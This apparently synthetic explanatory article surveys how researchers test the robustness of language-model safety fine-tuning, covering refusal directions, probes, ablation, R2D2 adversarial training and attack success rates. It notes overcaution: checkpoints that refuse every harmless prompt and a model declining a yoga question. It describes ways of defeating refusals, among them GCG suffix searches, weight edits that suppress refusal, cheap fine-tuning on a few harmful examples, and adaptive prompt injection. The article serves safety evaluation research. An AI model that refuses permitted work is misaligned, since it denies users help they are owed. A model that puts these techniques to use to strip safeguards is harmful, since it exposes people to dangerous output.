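# Testing the robustness of safety fine-tuning with internal monitoring and adversarial stress tests

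## Safety fine-tuning and the two ways of testing it

Safety fine-tuning is further training of a language model meant to make it refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. In the first round of training, the model learns to continue text on any subject. Developers then train it again, either on example conversations in which the assistant declines harmful requests, or with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards the answers people prefer. The chat model will then help with a birthday speech but decline to explain how to rob a bank. Developers save complete copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and can test each one separately.

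A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may still comply when attacked. Researchers study how robust its refusals are in two ways. Representation monitoring repeatedly measures the model's internal activations, across checkpoints or during use, without changing the model. A stress test tries to make the model produce harmful output by attacking its input, its activations or its weights (the numbers that training sets). Monitoring takes far fewer resources than stress testing, and the two methods yield different kinds of evidence.

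### Why refusals can fail

Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model on their own data to suit it to a product. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects the model's refusals. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. Although the training data were harmless, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Deliberate sabotage did far more damage. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost under 20 cents and raised the share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

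The same effect appears in newer models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. The kind of data mattered a lot. In the main experiment, short training runs on Alpaca weakened refusal in all seven models, by a median of 22 percentage points, while training on school mathematics problems weakened it in only one.

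An attacker can also change the prompt instead of the model. Automated search methods look for text that makes the model answer a harmful request when appended to it. The best known is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) lists its results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Llama-2 7B complied with none of the requests when asked directly and with 34.5% under GCG. Qwen 7B's compliance rose from 7.0% to 79.5%.

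A model can be called robust only against attackers with a stated kind of access who spend a stated amount of effort seeking a stated kind of harmful output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Their threat model has three parts: the criteria for counting an answer as a success for the attacker, the range of goals the attacker may have, and the conditions, such as access and resources, under which the attacker works.

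Changing any of these can greatly change the answer. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama-2 7B to suppress refusal. The edited model complied with 22.6% of harmful requests when given the developer's standing safety instructions and 79.9% without them. Attackers who can edit the weights can also delete the instructions, so the second figure is the relevant one for them.

The number of tries matters just as much. If a request succeeds with probability p on one try, it succeeds at least once in K independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01 and K = 392, this probability is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 unmodified requests from an earlier study, fifty times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The earlier study reported a 31% success rate for a single try, but it used different sampling settings and a different judge.

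The same 160 requests also show why testers need to state which harm they are measuring. They include a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, which few people would want a model to refuse. Of the ten requests on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy. A report that a model "is robust" therefore conveys very little unless it specifies the attacker, budget and harm.

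### Activations and the refusal direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a list of numbers for each token, typically a few thousand of them. These numbers are the activations. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the residual stream, the running record that all layers share. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own results to it:

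new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

The attention part moves information between tokens, and the MLP part (a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's numbers separately. Because layers only add to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the token's initial representation plus everything earlier layers have added.

A list of a few thousand numbers is also a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so one can ask where harmful requests lie in that space and where harmless ones do. Arditi and colleagues did so with 128 requests of each kind. They looked at the tokens of the chat template that follow the user's request, the fixed text that hands the turn to the assistant. At a chosen layer and token position, the refusal direction r is the difference between two averages:

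r = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

This technique is called difference-in-means. It gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal on another set of requests. The vector's length measures how far apart the two averages are, and its direction is the line along which they differ.

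Training changes these internal measurements, and drift is the change between a reference checkpoint and a later one. Researchers usually measure drift in the refusal direction by the cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors. This is the sum of the vectors' entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means no rotation, and a cosine of 0 means a rotation of 90 degrees. For example, if the space had only two dimensions and the refusal direction moved from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), both vectors would have length 1, so the cosine would be 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees.

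The cosine ignores length. If the new vector had been (0.4, 0.3), the cosine would still be 0.8, although the gap between harmful and harmless prompts would have halved. The two-dimensional example can also mislead, because in a space of thousands of dimensions two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.8 there indicates that the directions are very similar. The cosine does not show whether the model has become less safe.

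### Correlates and causes of refusal

Another common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. It typically multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. To compare checkpoints, an evaluator can fit a new probe on each to test whether the information is still present somewhere, or fit one probe at the start and freeze it to test whether the information is still in the same place.

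Cao and colleagues froze their probes, and the results depended heavily on which token they tested. At the last token of the user's request, the frozen probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A monitor at that position would have given no sign of this compliance. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, the probe's separation between the two kinds of request had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others. The near-perfect result at the end of the user's request is partly due to the test data, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. The probes did worse on requests from new sources, even before any fine-tuning, but the difference between the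 two positions remained.

A model can carry the information that a request is harmful and still answer it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that a probe's accuracy shows what information an activation contains but leaves open whether the model uses it. For a vision model that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that a probe could read the count from final-layer activations, though swapping them had no effect on the model's answer. Swapping certain middle-layer activations did change the answer, even though the probe could read very little from them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions should then confirm.

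Ablation is an intervention of this kind. It removes a direction or subspace from the activations while the model runs, so that the experimenter can see what behaviour changes. For an activation x and a refusal direction r̂ scaled to length 1, the formula is

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

where x · r̂ measures how far x extends along r̂. In the two-dimensional example, with r̂ = (1, 0), the activation (3, 2) becomes (0, 2): the first component disappears and the second stays as it was. Arditi and colleagues applied this at every layer and token position in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (weights). The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests; with the direction removed, refusals dropped and unsafe answers appeared. Adding the direction had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, now declined on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.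 This is much better evidence than a probe can give, because the behaviour changed when the experimenters changed the activations.

Drift also complicates ablation. If the refusal direction has moved from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), removing the old direction leaves the (0, 0.6) component of the new one. An evaluator who reuses the old direction on a later checkpoint may see refusals persist and wrongly conclude that the model is resilient.

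Arditi and colleagues claimed only to have shown that such a direction exists, and allowed that it might stand for "harm" or "danger" as much as for refusal. Later researchers still accept that one direction can switch refusal off, but have largely given up the idea that refusal consists of one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. In all the models they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions within which directions control refusal, though control became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew. They also found several directions that barely affect one another under ablation. In the small model Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together defeated refusal more often than removing the difference-in-means direction did.

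*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from declining to help with a crime to pointing out that a question is incomplete. The directions for these kinds were clearly different, with cosines mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect of making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Removing a direction had less uniform effects. Ablating the safety direction largely stopped refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

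A refusal direction that does not move during fine-tuning is evidence about only one part of a larger mechanism, which is a problem for monitoring. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) found cases where the training method that moved the direction more left the model complying with fewer harmful requests.

### Counting successful attacks

Stress tests usually measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted harmful requests for which a judge finds that the model complied. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", or, most often now, another language model. Phrase lists are crude because an answer that contains no refusal phrase may be gibberish, so Arditi and colleagues checked each answer for refusal phrases and also used a separate safety model to check it for harmful content.

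Judges make mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then on average

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If attacks on a model truly succeed 5% of the time, and a judge catches 90% of successes but miscounts 10% of failures as successes, the measured ASR is 0.045 + 0.095, or 14%, nearly three times the true rate. When attacks rarely succeed, most of the successes the judge counts may be errors. The judge's errors can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two models have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that a judge whose errors differ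 between attacks can rank the weaker of two attacks first.

A low ASR would be ambiguous even with a perfect judge, because a model that refuses everything scores zero, and so does a model so damaged that it produces only nonsense. Evaluators therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The requests they use often look harmful on the surface, like a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, a common test, contains 250 such prompts, and the over-refusal rate is the share of them that the model refuses. *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports early checkpoints that had an ASR of zero but also refused every safe prompt in XSTest.

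Results also depend on which model the attack was built for. In a fixed-source attack, the evaluator generates the attack once against one checkpoint and replays it unchanged on the others. Every checkpoint then faces the same material, so a difference in ASR reflects a difference between the models. But because the attack is tuned to one checkpoint, it may fail on another that is no more robust. An adaptive attack avoids this problem because the evaluator generates it afresh against the model or defence under test.

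Ready-made and adaptive attacks can give very different results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares them for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Defences with a low attack success rate (ASR) against a ready-made set of attacks had an ASR of up to 50% once the attacker could see the results and revise the attack. Real attackers can usually do this, so the adaptive figure is the better guide to what they would achieve. It is still a lower limit, because a stronger attack or a larger budget might succeed more often.

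### Dense monitoring and sparse attacks

Adaptive attacks take a lot of compute. In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, the GCG search ran for 500 steps on every request. An evaluator with 400 harmful requests would therefore need 200,000 search steps for each checkpoint, and would then have to generate the answers and have a judge score them. Reading the activations for the same requests only requires running the model once on each, with no answers to generate or score. A training run may produce dozens of checkpoints, so it makes sense to monitor many and attack a few, as Lan and colleagues did when they logged internal measurements throughout a run and generated fresh attacks at three points.

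That arrangement leaves internal measurements as the only evidence for long stretches of training. Cao and colleagues found some support for using such measurements in place of attacks that were not run. Among fine-tuned versions of the same model, the less separation their probe retained at the template's last token, the more harmful compliance had risen, with rank correlations between −0.69 and −0.93. But the amount of separation was not comparable across models. Versions of Qwen3-32B whose harmful compliance had risen by 11 to 20 points retained more separation than versions of Gemma-3-12B whose compliance had hardly changed. The study also used only plain harmful requests, which no attacker had tried to disguise or optimise, so it did not test whether separation predicts resistance to attack.

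In seven cases from 2025 and 2026, researchers monitored a model, attacked it, or did both. These cases bear on what each method can establish about robustness and whether either can replace the other. Replacing one with the other would mean using steady internal measurements to infer how a model responds to attacks, or using a failed attack to infer what is happening inside it.

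## A fine-tuning run monitored throughout and attacked at three checkpoints

Lan and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model in two ways and logged internal measurements throughout both runs. One run used a safety method that trains the model against attacks, and they generated fresh attacks at three checkpoints of that run. Early on, no attack succeeded, but the model also refused every harmless request in the tests. By the end, it answered most harmless requests, and fresh attacks succeeded on 61% of harmful ones, compared with 25% for old attacks replayed on the same model.

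Lan and colleagues also propose an explanation for the change based on the model's internals. As training went on, the best layer for controlling refusal moved from a late layer to the first one. This explanation is much less certain than the attack results, because different causes can produce the same values in some of the internal measurements.

### Training against a changing pool of attacks

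The safety method is Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HarmBench* along with the set of harmful requests of the same name. If a model is trained on a fixed list of attacks, attackers can write new ones. Generating new attacks at every training step would avoid this, but GCG took about 20 minutes on one A100 (a data-centre GPU) to produce one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model.

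R2D2 spreads the search over the whole training run. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each training step, it picks eight of them, improves them with five steps of GCG search against the current model, and trains the model to resist them. Every 50 training steps, it replaces a fifth of the pool with new starting points to keep the attacks varied.

In the version that Lan and colleagues used, training minimises the sum

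loss = clean loss + 0.5 × away loss + 0.5 × toward loss

The clean loss is the usual training loss on ordinary conversations, which should keep the model useful. The away loss is based on −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the harmful text the attack is meant to produce. This term is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 0.01 when p is 0.01, so training pushes hardest against the attacks that are working. The toward loss is based on −log q, where q is the probability of one fixed refusal sentence. Lan and colleagues computed the away and toward losses token by token.

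The search runs a total of 20,000 GCG steps over 500 training steps, or about 110 for each place in the pool. A full GCG attack may run for 500 steps on a single request, so the attacks in a later test can be much better optimised than those used in training.

For comparison, Lan and colleagues also gave the same base model, Mistral-7B, ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat-200k, a collection of general conversations also used for R2D2's clean loss. The two runs had the same length, learning rate and random seed. Both used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The ordinary run included no attacks and no loss that rewarded refusal, so it serves as a baseline but gives little evidence of how R2D2 compares with other safety methods.

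### Four layers of measurement

Lan and colleagues ran their lightest measurement throughout training. On fixed sets of harmful and safe prompts, they logged where the best refusal direction lay, how long it was, how well it separated the two sets, and how far it had turned from a reference direction. They call this a dense probe, although it compares average activations and uses no trained classifier. They used it only as a monitor and drew their main conclusions from other measurements.

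The researchers made a full set of geometric measurements at five checkpoints, which they call anchors. The first anchor, used as a reference, was the earliest checkpoint at which the model reliably refused their test prompts. It came at step 30 in the R2D2 run and step 5 in the ordinary run. The other anchors were steps 50, 100, 250 and 500.

At steps 50, 250 and 500 of both runs, the researchers then ablated the directions they had found, to test whether these controlled refusal. At the same steps, but only in the R2D2 run, they generated new attacks for 400 HarmBench requests using GCG and AutoDAN, which searches for less conspicuous jailbreak prompts.

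Four tests measured the model's behaviour. Fixed-source GCG attacks measured ASR throughout both runs, XSTest measured over-refusal, and StrongREJECT scored how much useful harmful information the answers contained. In a small audit, three annotators graded answers to 60 harmless prompts as clearly helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful, without knowing which checkpoint had produced them. The audit matters because a model that has stopped refusing may still give useless answers.

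Lan and colleagues published most of the compute costs:

| Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.2 |
| R2D2 training | 186.9 |
| Fixed-source attacks | 48.9 |
| Anchor geometry, ablations and XSTest | 3.7 |
| StrongREJECT | 3.0 |
| Audit of harmless prompts | 0.7 |
| Adaptive attacks | records not recovered |
| Total recovered | 245.5 |

The total leaves out 396 GPU-hours of failed, repeated and debugging jobs, three quarters of which were spent on the fixed-source attacks. The entry for adaptive attacks is also missing, and it would probably be the largest for testing. At the 20 minutes per request that Mazeika and colleagues report, GCG alone would take 400 GPU-hours for 400 requests at each of three checkpoints. This is only a rough estimate because their hardware and settings were different, but it is about a hundred times the compute used for the anchor geometry, ablations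 and XSTest together.

### How a direction becomes an admissible carrier

The geometric analysis starts from the harmful-minus-safe contrast that defines the refusal direction. Lan and colleagues computed this contrast at the last five token positions before the answer, in a range of layers that excludes the final 20%. They call each result a candidate carrier, a direction through which an experimenter might control refusal. A carrier is admissible if removing it hardly changes the model's output on safe prompts.

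They measured this side effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If P(w) is the model's normal probability for the next token w, and P′(w) is the probability after ablation, then

KL = sum over all w of P(w) × log(P(w) / P′(w))

The divergence, averaged over safe prompts, had to be at most 0.10. Suppose a model gives one possible next word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If ablation changes these to 0.75 and 0.25, the divergence is 0.07 and the direction passes, but a change to 0.7 and 0.3 gives a divergence of 0.12 and the direction fails.

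Among the admissible directions, Lan and colleagues chose the one with the highest score:

score = refusal part + compliance part − KL

To score refusal, they added the direction to the activations of safe prompts and took the cosine between the result and the average activation on harmful prompts. To score compliance, they removed the direction from the activations of harmful prompts and took the cosine between the result and the average activation on safe prompts. A carrier that made each group's activations match the other's exactly, with no side effects, would score 2.

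*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) introduced the original form of this score to find refusal directions without relying on lists of refusal phrases, which helps when a model refuses in unusual words. But the score does not subtract the similarity that existed before the intervention. If harmful and safe prompts already produce activations with a cosine similarity of 0.95, a direction that does nothing scores about 1.9.

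Something like this seems to have happened to Siu and colleagues with Gemma-2-27B, whose activations on harmful and harmless prompts were unusually similar. One version of their method chose a direction at layer 0, the first layer. Removing it produced essentially no compliance with harmful requests, and adding it caused almost no refusals of harmless ones. This is probably because they measured activations at the input to each layer. At the input to the first layer, a chat-template token's activation depends only on that token, which is the same for every request, so the contrast between harmful and harmless requests is zero.

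Arditi and colleagues guarded against such cases by also requiring that a direction, when added, make the model refuse harmless requests. All 13 directions they selected lay between roughly a quarter and four fifths of the way through the model. Lan and colleagues had no such requirement, so their ablations are the only check on whether a high-scoring carrier affects the model's behavior.

### Measuring spread and rotation

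Adversarial training might make refusal more robust by spreading it over more dimensions, so that an attacker has more to suppress. To test this, Lan and colleagues stacked the contrasts from all the candidate layers and positions into one matrix and computed its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. These describe how far the contrasts extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Each direction's share of the total energy is

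qᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

and the effective rank is

effective rank = exp(−sum of qᵢ × log qᵢ)

If K directions have equal shares, the effective rank is K. If two directions have shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the sum is 0.95 × 0.051 + 0.05 × 2.996, or about 0.199, and the effective rank is e^0.199, or about 1.22. So a value near 1.22 means one direction dominates.

Lan and colleagues also report the participation ratio, 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, which is 1.10 in this example. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that this ratio never exceeds the effective rank and gives similar results. Effective ranks from different papers may not be comparable, because definitions vary. *Effective Rank Analysis and Regularization for Enhanced 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2024) defines the shares with singular values instead of their squares,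 which would raise the effective rank in this example from 1.22 to 1.62.

A more serious problem is that Lan and colleagues stacked the contrasts without first scaling them to the same length. Suppose two layers produce perpendicular contrasts, one ten times as long as the other. Their energy shares are 100/101 and 1/101, so the effective rank is 1.06. If the contrasts were scaled to equal length, it would be 2. Activations tend to be larger in later layers, so the statistic probably describes mainly those layers. It could stay flat even if refusal spread to earlier layers.

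Principal angles measure how far a whole subspace has turned. The first is the smallest angle between any line in one subspace and any line in the other. The next is the smallest angle among lines perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. For two pages of a book opened at 50 degrees, the first principal angle is 0, because both pages contain the spine, and the second is 50 degrees. Lan and colleagues compared the three leading directions of the stacked matrix at each anchor with those at the reference checkpoint, and used the largest of the three principal angles as their main measure of drift.

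That choice gives weight to directions that may hardly matter. In both runs the leading direction held at least 95% of the energy, so a large angle could come entirely from the second and third directions, which together held at most 5%.

### What happened in the two runs

The table gives the main results for the R2D2 run at the three checkpoints where Lan and colleagues generated new attacks.

| | Step 50 | Step 250 | Step 500 |
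|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-source GCG ASR | 0% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| Adaptive GCG ASR | 0% | 41.5% | 61.3% |
| Adaptive AutoDAN ASR | 0% | 15.8% | 27.0% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 100% | 66.4% | 22.8% |
| Clearly helpful answers to harmless prompts | 0% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Clearly or partly helpful answers | 0% | 63.3% | 86.7% |
| Layer of the best admissible carrier | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of that carrier | 1.94 | 1.13 | 1.07 |

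At step 50, neither fixed nor fresh attacks succeeded on any of the 400 requests, but the model was useless because it also refused all 250 safe prompts in XSTest and all 60 harmless prompts in the audit. Refusing every prompt is an easy way to satisfy the away and toward losses, and the model may have learned to do that first.

A gap between replayed and new attacks appeared at step 250. Replayed GCG attacks succeeded on 14 of 400 requests, which would have made the model look nearly secure, but new GCG attacks succeeded on 166. At step 500 the difference was still 36 percentage points. The replayed attacks correctly showed that the model was becoming more vulnerable, but they greatly underestimated what an attacker could achieve.

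GCG worked better than AutoDAN at both late checkpoints, even though R2D2 trains against GCG. Mazeika and colleagues had found that their R2D2 model gained the least protection against attacks unlike GCG. In the run by Lan and colleagues, the training did not provide lasting protection even against GCG.

In the ordinary run, fixed-source ASR stayed between 50% and 59% from step 50 onwards, and over-refusal between 6% and 8%. At step 500, R2D2 seems clearly better, with a fixed-source ASR of 25.0% against the ordinary model's 57.8%. But Lan and colleagues ran no adaptive attacks on the ordinary model, so nobody knows how much of this advantage would remain under them. R2D2's adaptive GCG figure of 61.3% is already higher than the ordinary model's fixed-source figure. Fresh attacks on the ordinary model might well have succeeded even more often, though this would need to be tested.

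R2D2 also did better on StrongREJECT at the end of training, with a mean score of 0.264 against 0.465, where higher means more harmful. Part of the score may reflect the judge's errors, because the R2D2 reference checkpoint scored 0.126 even though it refused every harmless prompt and had a fixed-source ASR of zero.

In the R2D2 model, the best admissible carrier stayed at layers 23 and 24 through step 100 and was at layer 0 by step 250. Its score fell from 1.84 to 1.13 over the same interval. This large change came just as attacks began to succeed. But over-refusal on XSTest also fell, from 100% to 66%, so a simple test of the model's answers would have provided the same warning. The ordinary run already had an early-layer carrier at step 50, and its ASR was far higher. The R2D2 run had only one such move between two anchors, which is too little evidence to tell whether the carrier's position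 has any connection with robustness beyond the fact that the model had stopped refusing everything.

Effective rank stayed between 1.23 and 1.27 across both runs, while adaptive ASR in the R2D2 run went from 0% to 61%. A developer who monitored only effective rank would have missed this change. Lan and colleagues conclude that refusal did not expand into more dimensions, which is possible, but the dominance of long contrasts makes the evidence weak.

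If refusal remained concentrated, the fixed refusal sentence may be part of the reason. In a one-billion-parameter model, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked repetitive refusal openings to the concentration of refusal in a few dimensions. More varied openings could make refusal harder to remove by ablation. Adversarial training can also change the number of dimensions. *Latent adversarial training LAT improves the representation* describes a method that disturbs the model's activations during training and appeared to spread refusal over more components. The resulting model resisted ablation better than the two models it was compared with.

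The drift figures suggest that there is no simple link between rotation and robustness, which is a reason to doubt that drift alone measures safety. By step 500 the largest principal angle was 42.6 degrees in the R2D2 run and 53.3 degrees in the ordinary run, which had the higher fixed-source ASR. But the R2D2 angle is measured from step 30 and the ordinary run's from step 5. Models often change quickly early in training, so the earlier starting point may have increased the ordinary run's angle. Lan and colleagues also used a separate set of candidate directions for each run, and they advise against comparing absolute geometry scores between the two. The figures therefore cannot show which model's refusal mechanism changed more.

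### Why removing the carrier increased refusal

Lan and colleagues ablated the best carrier at its own layer and then, in a separate test, a three-dimensional subspace built from that layer's contrasts. In the late R2D2 checkpoints both ablations made the model refuse more:

| R2D2 checkpoint and ablation | Fixed-source ASR | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Step 250, none | 3.5% | 66.4% |
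| Step 250, one direction | 0.3% | 76.4% |
| Step 250, three dimensions | 0% | 98.8% |
| Step 500, none | 25.0% | 22.8% |
| Step 500, one direction | 0.3% | 36.4% |
| Step 500, three dimensions | 0% | 96.8% |

Removing the three dimensions at step 500 also lowered the share of harmless prompts that got at least a partly helpful answer, from 86.7% to 38.3%. Lan and colleagues conclude that a small carrier controls refusal in the late model. They also conclude that this control is tied to usefulness, because making the model refuse more attacks makes it refuse more harmless requests too. Joad and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added refusal directions to a model.

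Lan and colleagues removed this direction and did not add it. Their compliance score is high when removing a direction moves harmful prompts towards compliance, but removing the chosen direction moved the model towards refusal. The large change in behaviour shows that the intervention has a causal effect, but this effect is the opposite of the one that justified selecting the direction.

At step 500 the total score was 1.07 and the refusal part was about 0.20. Since the KL term lies between 0 and 0.10, the compliance part must have been between about 0.87 and 0.97. A compliance part this high could mean that removing the direction made harmful prompts look much more like safe ones, or that they already looked like safe ones and the removal changed little. The score can't distinguish between these, but the increase in refusals fits the second better.

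A direction at layer 0 is also an odd candidate for controlling refusal. After one layer of processing, the activation at a template token can hold little more than a mixture of information about the words in the request, so the contrast there may largely reflect differences in vocabulary between the harmful and safe prompt sets. Late layers may still separate the two sets well, as Lan and colleagues point out, while their directions no longer meet the KL limit. In that case, the layer 0 direction could have been selected as the best of those that still met the limit, without anything having moved from layer 24 to layer 0.

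The extra refusals have at least two other possible explanations. One is that ablation produced activations unlike any that occurred in training. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) points out that harmless prompts do not always have values near zero along the refusal direction, and in Llama-3-8B they do not. Setting the value to zero therefore does not necessarily stop refusals, and it may push the activations outside their normal range. R2D2 had trained the model in this run to answer strange-looking attack text with a fixed refusal. If ablation makes ordinary requests look strange to the model too, it may respond to them in the same way.

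The other explanation is that disturbing the first layer may have broken the attack strings without making the model any more robust. GCG strings are finely tuned, and Lan and colleagues replayed old ones during the ablations. This would explain why removing one direction at step 500 cut ASR from 25% to 0.3% while over-refusal rose only from 22.8% to 36.4%. It is also consistent with the ordinary run, where removing one direction barely changed ASR. A model with no safety training may comply without help from the attack string, so breaking the string would make little difference. Removing a random direction from the same layer, or generating new attacks against the ablated model, would help show which explanation is right.

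Some of the ablation figures also seem to come from a smaller set of requests. The unrounded value of the 0.3% is 0.0031, or one success in 320, while the figures without ablation fit a total of 400 requests. This hardly affects the large drops in the R2D2 run, but it makes small differences in the ordinary run, such as 57.8% against 56.6%, impossible to interpret. Lan and colleagues also applied the KL limit only to single directions, not to the three-dimensional subspace, which had the largest effects.

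The early carriers may not be the directions that control refusal. Through step 100 the model refused safe prompts as well as harmful ones, so any direction whose removal switched refusal off would also have changed the output on safe prompts a great deal and failed the KL limit. The high early scores do little to rule this out. If harmful and safe prompts both led to the same refusal, their activations may have been similar from the start, and a direction with no effect could have scored nearly as well.

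Siu and colleagues instructed models to refuse every request and tested how well directions could be found. Their method still worked well when the instruction affected only the prompts used to choose among directions, but the results became unpredictable when it also affected the prompts used to compute them. In that second case, the ASR from ablation fell by about 72 percentage points for Qwen2.5-72B but rose for Llama-3.1-8B. The early R2D2 checkpoints resemble the second case, although their refusals came from training rather than an instruction.

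At step 50, removing the three-dimensional subspace reduced refusals on XSTest from 100% to 0%, but in the audit of harmless prompts, every answer was now empty or nonsensical. Lan and colleagues rightly treat this as a breakdown of the model's output and not as a recovery of helpfulness. The drop in refusals therefore does not prove that the subspace controlled refusal.

### How far the results extend

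All the results come from one base model and one random seed. With another seed, the early phase of total refusal might end sooner, or the model might reach a different balance between refusal and helpfulness at step 500. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may also depend on the LoRA settings, the length of training and the choice of checkpoints.

R2D2 has produced a much more robust model elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues also started from Mistral 7B, trained for 500 steps and used the same pool settings, but their model had an ASR of 5.9% under GCG, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. It also kept most of its conversational ability, scoring 6.0 on MT-Bench against 6.5 for a comparable Mistral model. One known difference is that Mazeika and colleagues gave the away and toward losses full weight, whereas Lan and colleagues halved them. The tests may have differed too. The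 61.3% therefore comes from one training run and should not be taken as a general estimate of how well R2D2 works.

Lan and colleagues do not claim to have shown adaptive robustness. Their fresh attacks used two methods at three checkpoints of one run, and did not include human-written jailbreaks, attacks that use only the model's answers, or multi-turn conversations. They describe the 60-prompt audit as a sanity check and the ablations as diagnostic tools that nobody should deploy as a defence. They also do not separate the model's recognition of harm from its decision to refuse, so a carrier may reflect both.

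They also do not claim that R2D2 gives a model backup mechanisms for refusal. To show that, an experimenter would have to remove one carrier and find that the model still refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. None of the ablations in the R2D2 run had that result.

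## Internal measurements as a warning that safety is being lost

None of the internal measurements in the R2D2 run clearly tracked robustness, but that was a single run of one model. Other researchers are more optimistic about such measurements. If fine-tuning changes a model's activations before it changes the answers, developers could stop training or run a stress test before refusals fail. *RefusalGuard* (2026) gives some reason to expect a connection, because internal drift and attack success rate rose together during fine-tuning of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on just ten harmful examples.

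Three other studies from 2026 make the best case for monitoring. They show that harmless fine-tuning can damage a model's activations along with its safety, that drift scores can change before task accuracy falls much, and that probes can detect most harmful answers. None shows that an internal measurement gives advance warning of lost robustness during training.

### Guard models damaged by harmless fine-tuning

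A guard model is a classifier that checks for unsafe content, usually for another model. Companies may fine-tune a guard on their own data, as they do with chat models. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects Granite Guardian 3.0-2B, LlamaGuard-3-8B and WildGuard (7B). They trained each guard for three passes over 2,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, which took fewer than 200 training steps.

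WildGuard became clearly less safe after fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues gave it harmful requests from four standard collections and had LlamaGuard judge the answers. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, which is consistent with an increase from 36 to 67 successes in 392 requests. It rose on all four collections, although on HarmBench the increase was only about three requests. The researchers describe no attempt to optimise the requests against the model, so a determined attacker might succeed much more often.

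To measure the internal damage, they first found 32 directions that captured most of the variation in the original model's activations on a set of harmful and harmless prompts, with extra weight on the difference between the two groups. Their drift score is

drift = average length of (new activation − old activation), counting only movement along the 32 directions

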